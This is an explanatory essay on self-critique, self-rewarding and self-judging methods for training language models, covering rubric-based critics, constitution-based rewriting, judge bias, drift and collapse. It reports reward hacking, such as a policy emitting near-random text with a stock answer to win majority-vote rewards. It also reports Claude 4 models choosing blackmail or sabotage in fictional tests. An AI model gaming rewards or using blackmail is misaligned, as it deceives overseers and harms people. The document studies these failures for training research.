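The Chinese company Moonshot used self-critique in large-scale reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a system for tasks such as creative writing, where no program can check the answer. The model writes several answers to a prompt, then acts as critic, comparing them in pairs under three kinds of rubric. Core rubrics express general values, prescriptive rubrics aim to prevent reward hacking, and human annotators write further rubrics for particular kinds of instruction. A DigitalOcean tutorial lists clarity and conversational fluency among the core values. The prescriptive rules it lists include bans on opening with praise and on self-justification. Both could sway a critic without improving the answer.

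The policy's loss for each answer has the same form as SPPO's:

$$\left[ r(x,y) - \bar r(x) - \tau \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y \mid x)} \right]^2$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average reward of the answers to that prompt, and $\tau$ controls how far the policy moves. As in GRPO, an answer with a below-average reward becomes a negative example.

The critic first learns to judge from preference data, then continues training during reinforcement learning on the policy's latest answers to tasks with verifiable results, such as mathematics and programming. Learning to recognise correct solutions is meant to improve its judgement of writing and other subjective work too. The verifiable tasks give the loop an external check that the self-rewarding method of Yuan and colleagues lacks.

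The check doesn't cover everything the critic grades. A critic can learn from mathematics that a confident wrong answer is bad, but it can learn little there about whether a poem is sentimental. The model's headline benchmark results reflect its whole training, so they can't show how much the self-critique contributed.

*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) tests this more directly, in a setting where success can be verified. A model with 4 billion parameters breaks a crafting task into subtasks, writes a rubric for each and scores its own work. The table gives average success rates.

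| Who writes and applies the rubrics | Success |
|---|---|
| Kimi writes, the policy scores | 71.41% |
| The policy does both | 72.26% |
| Kimi does both | 73.10% |
| The policy does both, after training its rubrics against verified outcomes | 74.84% |

The first three results are close enough that chance could explain much of the difference. Training the rubrics against verified outcomes added 2.6 points, and a small model grading itself then did slightly better than one graded by a much larger model. This supports using checkable results to train a critic, but only for tasks of the same kind. Kimi K2's design relies on the assumption that the benefit extends to writing, which these results do not test.

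### The principles and how a model reads them

A written principle can be applied differently over the course of training even if its wording stays the same. One of Bai and colleagues' principles favours the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. It doesn't define such a person, so the judgement depends on the feedback model. Kimi K2's critic has even more freedom, because it is allowed to weigh most rubrics against what the Kimi K2 report calls its "internal priors".

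*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) measured how well a list of principles accounts for people's preferences by having a model apply the list. It used two prompts. One relied on the model's existing knowledge of human preferences to fill gaps in the principles, and the other discouraged this so that small differences between lists would show up. Without such a control, good labels may reflect the model's existing knowledge more than the principles.

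Longer lists of principles aren't necessarily better. Bai and colleagues found that the number of principles had no significant effect on how harmless the revisions were, though they expected more principles to make the answers more varied. *C3AI* (2025) found that 15 principles, selected from an original 58, were enough for an effective constitution.

When a model expands a standard into its own rubric, the rubric can also mislead it. In *C2* (2026), good self-written rubrics substantially improved a model's judgements, while poor ones made them worse than they were with no rubric. The method therefore trains one model to write rubrics and another to reject unhelpful ones. Weaker models had trouble telling good rubrics from poor ones and sometimes rejected good ones.

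Anthropic's standard has grown from 16 principles, which Bai and colleagues said they chose in an ad hoc way, into a long document. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and states that it plays a crucial role in training. Several Claude models are listed as authors. The text is still fixed while a given model trains on it, but earlier models had some part in writing it.

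### Rewriting in Anthropic's recent training

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe a use of this document that resembles the first stage of Constitutional AI. They were trying to fix a failure in Claude 4 models, which sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional tests where an unethical act would serve their goals. One of their datasets consists of conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. They produced it as follows:

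1. They divided the constitution into sections and generated situations related to them.
2. Claude drafted a user's message for each situation, then reviewed and improved it.
3. Claude answered the message, with temporary instructions that encouraged answers in line with the constitution.
4. Claude reread the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better.
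5. The model trained on the rewritten answers by supervised fine-tuning.

As in 2022, the method discards the draft answer and uses no negative examples. The rewriting in step 4 made the largest difference. Models trained without it behaved badly in 19% of tests, compared with about 1% for the full procedure. When only the improvement of the user's message was left out, the rate was 2%, and the difference from the full procedure was within the margin of error.

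Selecting among the model's own answers worked much less well. In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues put Claude in dilemmas much like those in the tests and kept about 10,000 conversations in which it behaved properly. Training on these reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. Selecting conversations by the scores of the preference model used in Claude's regular training did even worse, apparently because those scores were also unreliable in these situations. The rate fell to about 3% when temporary instructions led Claude to explain its ethical reasoning in the training conversations.

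These results suggest that the quality of the positive examples can matter more than being able to rank the model's own outputs. They don't show whether using the drafts as negatives would have helped, because the experiments compared sets of positives. The tests cover a small number of scenarios. Training on conversations modelled closely on the tests improved the test results but didn't reduce misbehaviour in a broader automated audit, while training on the advice dataset improved results on both.

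## Drift and collapse when the standard moves with the model

Anthropic's constitution stays the same while a model trains on it. In many other training loops, the policy's progress changes which outputs count as good. The comparison point can rise, the judge can change, or training can treat newer outputs as better just because they are newer.

A rising comparison point is the mildest of these changes. As with partial credit in GRPO, an answer can turn from a positive example into a negative one once the policy's typical answers improve, even if the judge is frozen. The judge still ranks any two answers as before, so a better answer never becomes a worse one unless the judge's preferences form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors.

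A changing judge can reverse the ranking of two answers without any cycle. In self-rewarding, the judge shares its weights with the policy, so training the model to answer also changes how it grades. Iterative GRPO uses a separate reward model but keeps training it on the policy's outputs. Drift occurs when the outputs scored as good change during training, as measured against a fixed standard. Drift can be an improvement if the old judge was wrong, but the loop provides no way to tell whether it is.

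### When newer counts as better

T-SPIN treats a later answer as better than the original model's, with a small weight. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, build a reward model's training data on the same idea. They wanted to keep the reward model accurate as the policy changes, without paying people for new comparisons. Their method works as follows:

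1. The policy writes five answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the policy trains on the resulting pairs with DPO.
2. Of the versions saved during training, the method keeps the one whose answers most often outscore the previous policy's.
3. The old and new policies both answer a separate set of prompts. The new policy's answer becomes the positive and the old policy's the negative.
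4. A filter removes a pair if the reward model scores the old answer much higher, by at least one standard deviation of its scores for old answers.
5. A copy of the original reward model trains on the remaining pairs, mixed with pairs that the original reward model labelled.

Without the last two steps, the rule could reinforce itself. By the density-ratio result for paired comparisons, a reward model trained only on such pairs would learn $\log(\pi_t/\pi_{t-1})$ plus a constant, where $\pi_t$ is the new policy and $\pi_{t-1}$ the old one. It would reward whatever the last update had made more likely. The next exact KL-penalised update would then be

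$$\pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_t \left(\frac{\pi_t}{\pi_{t-1}}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

so each change in log-odds would be $1/\beta$ times the previous one. With $\beta = 1$, a policy that had moved from 50% to 60% for some type of answer would continue to 69%, 77% and 84%, whether or not those answers were any good. With $\beta = 0.5$, it would reach 94% after two more rounds.

The filter and the restart from the original reward model limit this. Two policy updates raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 23.1% to 54.1%, compared with 47.2% after three rounds of iterative DPO with a frozen reward model. The updated reward model was also better than the original for training a Mistral model, which suggests that it had learned more than patterns specific to the Llama policy's latest outputs.

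Most of the benefit probably came from training the reward model on the policy's newer answers, and the assumption that newer answers are better may have contributed little. When Shi and colleagues instead labelled the same kind of pairs by the old reward model's scores, the policy's win rate fell by less than a point, and the reward model did slightly better on a standard test.

A longer run shows where the assumption fails. Shi and colleagues split the policy's training prompts into four parts and updated the policy four times:

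| Policy update | New policy's win rate over the old, according to the reward model | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.5% | 34.7% |
| 2 | 67.3% | 41.0% |
| 3 | 65.1% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 57.7% | 40.3% |

After the fourth update, the reward model still rated the new policy higher, but the policy's score on the outside benchmark fell. The method stops when the win rate falls below 60%, so it would have rejected this update. The researchers chose that threshold with the first update's 63.5% win rate in mind, and a different model might need a different threshold.

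### Do judges favour their own text?

A judge that shares the policy's weights might also prefer the policy's text because that text resembles its own. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. Each model then chose the better of two summaries and, in a separate test, the one it had written. The models tended to favour their own summaries, and GPT-4 identified its own with 73.5% accuracy. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 changed how well they identified their own text, and their preference for it changed roughly in proportion. Panickssery and colleagues note that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. The judgements were also noisy, with a swap in the order of the summaries reversing GPT-4's choice in 25% of cases and Llama 2's in 89%.

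Later work found that much of the apparent bias arises because a model that can't solve a problem is also likely to judge answers to it poorly, so it may pick its own wrong answer by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. On AlpacaEval, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers a 39.1% chance of being the better one, only 6.8 percentage points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. For Gemma 2 9B, the difference was 22.9 points. After this correction, about half of the biases found in earlier experiments were no longer statistically significant.

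Style and labels also affect how much a model prefers its own outputs when judging. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, asked ten models to judge sets of story constraints chosen from a shared list, which removed differences in writing style. The preference disappeared when the judges didn't know the source, but labelling a set as the judge's own raised its score, even when the label was false. Hiding the source had less effect on ordinary text. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did, and hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges preferred their own answers even when scoring with rubrics, and more strongly when they identified the answers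 as their own.

The effect of a judge's bias toward its own model's answers depends on where the candidates come from. In plain self-rewarding, both answers in a pair come from the judge's own model, so a bias that raises both scores equally doesn't change their ranking. The bias matters when the judge compares the policy's answers with text from humans or another model. A policy that grades its own answers against demonstrations could then label good demonstrations as negatives. The bias may also be stronger for the policy's more typical answers, in which case self-judging would reduce variety even when the policy generated every candidate.

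### Successive judges disagree

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, measured how much a model's rankings of its own outputs change from one round to the next. They considered 7-billion-parameter models too weak to write reliable grades, so they used the reward implied by DPO, with the original model as the reference. This reward is higher for responses that training has made more likely since the start.

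Wang and colleagues had the current model and its predecessor rank the same five answers to each prompt. They measured agreement as the share of answer pairs that both models put in the same order, which would average 50% for unrelated rankings. In ordinary self-rewarding on Llama-3, agreement was 39% in one round and 46% in the next. These levels are doubtful because the paper also reports positive Spearman correlations (0.36 and 0.50). With five answers, average correlations that high are impossible if the rankings disagree on most pairs. The finding that agreement was higher with their own method, CREAM, is probably more reliable, since it held on every measure they used.

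CREAM uses the agreement rate $C$ to make the labels less certain. Each pair enters the DPO loss in its original order with weight $C$ and in reverse with weight $1-C$. At 73% agreement, the loss is smallest when the gap between the two implied rewards is about 1, whereas the standard DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows. But CREAM averages $C$ over all prompts, so it makes clear and doubtful labels equally uncertain.

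The table gives average accuracy on five tests of reasoning and knowledge.

| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | 80.24 | 80.99 | 80.71 | 79.32 | 75.55 | 68.59 |
| CREAM | 80.24 | 81.72 | 83.37 | 83.65 | 83.08 | 82.73 |

Ordinary self-rewarding collapsed here, meaning it caused a lasting loss of measured performance. The loss was barely visible after two rounds. On the weaker Llama-2, however, accuracy fell from 49.35 to 40.08 in two rounds, whereas training with an outside reward model, helped by the tests' own answer labels, raised it to 59.35. Label quality therefore mattered more than repeated training.

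Agreement between judges is still a poor substitute for accuracy. Two judges that always preferred the longer answer would agree perfectly.

### Majority votes as the reward

Some methods reward a model for agreeing with its own most common answer. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model write 32 solutions to each maths problem. A solution earned 1 if its final answer matched the most common one and 0 otherwise. If 20 solutions reach the same wrong answer and 12 reach the right one, the average reward is 0.625. The wrong solutions are then 0.375 above average and the right ones 0.625 below it, so every correct solution is wrongly used as a negative example.

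Rewarding agreement with the majority answer works as long as the majority is usually right. On two of three training sets, the policy roughly matched the best results of training on the true answers. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, it did as well at first, peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then got much worse. The reward jumped just as accuracy fell, because the policy had started to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which earns the full reward for agreement.

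*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the most likely answer to a question towards 1, even if that answer is wrong. This explains why the policy becomes certain, but not why it gives the same answer to different questions. That happens because the model uses the same weights for every question, and a single stock answer can be easier to learn than thousands of separate ones. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example in which a model answered 0 to both a chemistry problem and a physics problem, even though it had worked out the correct answer to each in its reasoning.

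When Shafayat and colleagues trained on just the 30 problems of a competition, the policy also settled on one answer per problem, but accuracy stayed high, so a model can lose diversity without becoming less accurate. They suggest that training stops by itself once the answers to such a small set agree, because no gradient is left.

Fixing the labels in advance prevented the collapse. The starting model voted once on every problem, and the policy then trained on those stored votes. This worked about as well as using changing votes and was much more stable, even though some of the stored labels must have been wrong. Training on the easiest third of the problems also delayed reward hacking. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports similar sharp declines with majority voting in three other Qwen models, but the question of when training without labels works is unsettled, according to *Wrong Votes, Right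 Gradients* (2026).

### When the model also writes the problems

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) studied a loop in which a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the problems as well as solving them. Each problem consisted of a short Python program and an input, and the solver had to predict what the program would print. Both roles were trained with GRPO.

The experiment varied three things:

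- **The solver's reward.** It depended either on matching the program's real output or on the share of the 16 sampled answers that agreed with each other.
- **The problem-writer's reward.** It rose as the solver's accuracy fell. The reference for accuracy was either the program's real output or the output that the problem-writer had claimed.
- **The filter.** When on, it ran each program twice and admitted the problem only if the program worked and gave the same output both times. When off, it admitted anything in a readable format.

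A repeat of the experiment used a small artificial language with 15 operators that the model had not seen before. Its programs are deterministic and always output a single integer. The table gives accuracy at the end of training.

| Filter | Problem-writer's reference | Solver's reward | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | Real output | Real output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
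| On | Real output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Own claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Real output | Real output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Own claim | Real output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Real output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Own claim | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, every run that used the filter learned, and every run without it collapsed. Even a solver graded on real outputs failed without the filter, because the training problems filled up with programs whose output depended on chance or on how Python displays numbers. In the artificial language, where such programs can't exist, solvers graded on real outputs stayed near their starting accuracy. Solvers rewarded for agreement got worse in both settings. In Python, their agreement approached 100% within about 200 steps while their accuracy fell almost to zero.

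With the filter off and agreement as the solver's reward, training in Python unexpectedly collapsed faster when the problem-writer used real outputs than when it relied on its own claims. Pu and colleagues suggest that the better-informed problem-writer produced cleaner problems, on which the solver could reach a false consensus more quickly. This explanation fits poorly with their argument that agreement is easiest on ambiguous problems. In the artificial language, the run with the better-informed problem-writer ended with higher accuracy. The faster collapse is a result from one setting, and its cause remains uncertain.

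The researchers also let a fixed share of the invalid programs through the filter. In these runs, agreement was the reward and the problem-writer relied on its own claims. At 5%, accuracy barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668, but the gap between agreement and accuracy on the training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy was still 0.651 at 20% but only 0.004 at 40%. Starting with a strict filter and loosening it to 5% after 150 steps also hurt. But late in training, the strict filter let fewer than 1% of the proposed problems into the pool, and learning stalled.

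Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter matters more than the reward. But the filter is itself an anchor, because it runs every program and the model can't influence the result. Rewarding agreement also isn't always safe on a clean set of problems. The DAPO problems came from people and had definite answers, yet training with majority voting still collapsed on them. The filtered Python runs may have avoided collapse because the problems were easier, the KL penalty was ten times stronger, or training ended after at most 700 steps.

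SPIN, SPPO and GRPO normally use prompts that the policy doesn't write, so their training data can't fill up with bad problems in this way. But if a question has no definite answer, labelling some of the policy's answers as negatives still adds noise, however carefully the developers design the reward. Such questions are much harder to filter out in chat, which has no equivalent of running a program twice.

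### Imitating your own outputs

Model collapse usually refers to a different loop, in which a model learns to imitate its own outputs as positive examples. If 1% of a model's outputs are of some rare type and it trains on 100 samples, there is a 37% chance that none of them is of that type. A model that copied the samples exactly would then stop producing that type, and later rounds couldn't bring it back. With negative examples, sampling an output makes it less likely instead. Methods in which a judge ranks the policy's answers fall in between, since only the judge's selection separates them from plain imitation.

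Whether errors keep growing in this loop depends largely on whether the original data are kept. If each generation's outputs replace the previous training set, errors build up. According to *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026), theoretical work by Matthias Gerstgrasser and others shows that errors stay bounded if the real data remain in the training set while synthetic data accumulate. SPIN has a similar safeguard because every pair includes a demonstration.

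Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026), in *Language Generation with Replay*, ask when a model's own outputs make learning impossible in principle. In their setting, an adversary picks a hidden language from a known collection and shows the generator examples one at a time. The generator succeeds if, from some point on, it produces only valid strings that it hasn't yet been shown. With replay, the adversary may also show the generator its own earlier outputs, including invalid ones. Ignoring every repeated output doesn't fully solve the problem, because the adversary can hold back a real example until the generator has produced the same string.

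The effect of replay depends on the generator's goal. If the generator must succeed after a fixed number of distinct examples that is the same for every language, replay makes no difference. If the required number may depend on the language, replay makes some otherwise solvable collections unsolvable. If the generator must name a language from the collection instead of producing strings, replay can prevent success even when the collection is finite. These are worst-case results about validity, so they don't predict how fast a real model loses variety.

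Experiments have often found a faster loss than theory predicts, and Liu and Han traced part of it to a software setting. Random sampling uses a seed, a number that determines the sequence of random draws. In vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, if a batch of requests has one seed, every request uses the same draws. Sampling then tends to pick the same tokens at the same positions in unrelated texts. Fine-tuning makes those tokens more likely, and if the next generation uses the same seed, sampling picks them even more often.

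Liu and Han retrained small models on their own text for three generations and measured the share of four-word sequences that were unique. For one StableLM model, this share fell from 0.98 to 0.15 when all requests used the same seed in every generation. It stayed at 0.95 when the shared seed changed each generation, and above 0.99 when every request had its own seed. Seven models from five families lost diversity quickly with a repeated shared seed but not with separate seeds. This rapid loss didn't appear at a lower sampling temperature, which makes the choice of tokens less random.

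The seed is only part of the explanation, because even with separate seeds, five of eight models changed slowly and three became incoherent within three generations. Liu and Han didn't test loops with negatives. There, a repeated seed could give the policy similar negatives in every round, so using a separate seed for each request is a simple precaution in those loops too.

### Detecting drift

A rising score can mean better outputs or a more generous judge. Keeping a frozen copy of the first judge separates the two. Let $\bar J_t(Y_s)$ be the average grade that the judge from round $t$ gives the outputs from round $s$. Then

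$$\bar J_t(Y_t) - \bar J_0(Y_0) = \big[\bar J_0(Y_t) - \bar J_0(Y_0)\big] + \big[\bar J_t(Y_t) - \bar J_0(Y_t)\big]$$

When the judge is updated along with the model, a change in the average grade combines a change in the outputs with a change in the judge. Grading the new outputs with a frozen copy of the original judge separates the two. If the average grade rises from 6.0 to 7.5, but the frozen judge gives the new outputs only 6.4, then 0.4 points of the rise come from the outputs and 1.1 from the judge.

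A frozen judge keeps its original weaknesses, so a policy that exploits them will seem to improve. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 150 comparisons in which length, formatting or tone could mislead them. GPT-5.1 chose the better answer 54% of the time without written criteria and 75% with them.

Another check is to have each round's judge regrade a fixed set of outputs. Because the outputs don't change, any difference in grades beyond the judge's random variation comes from the judge. Changes in ranking matter more than changes in the average, since adding a point to every grade leaves the training pairs the same, while reversing a ranking swaps a positive and a negative. This check doesn't test how the judge grades kinds of output that the policy starts producing later, or establish whether a changed ranking is a mistake.

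Detecting drift requires human labels or verified answers. Shafayat and colleagues found that about 1% of the DAPO dataset, roughly 170 problems with known answers, was enough to show when to stop training. Such a set must resemble the training task. When Pu and colleagues admitted 40% of invalid programs, accuracy on the trained task was almost zero, but the average over several tasks was slightly above its starting value. Confident or well-formatted answers can also mislead people, and people can label only a small sample.

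Diversity measures need no labels, but they can miss serious failures. One of Liu and Han's models wrote long runs of symbols in 93% of its samples, yet almost all its four-word sequences were unique. The collapsed majority-vote policy wrote nearly random text before giving the same answer to every problem, so it could have scored highly on a measure of varied wording too. Counting distinct final answers across problems would have revealed that failure. The KL divergence from the starting model also jumped when that policy collapsed, but it measures only how far the policy has moved. In methods such as SPIN that reset the reference policy, developers have to measure the divergence from the original model.

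The earliest warning in these experiments was a widening gap between the policy's reward and its accuracy on the same problems. In Pu and colleagues' runs, this gap had nearly tripled when 5% of invalid programs were admitted, while accuracy on the test problems still looked normal.
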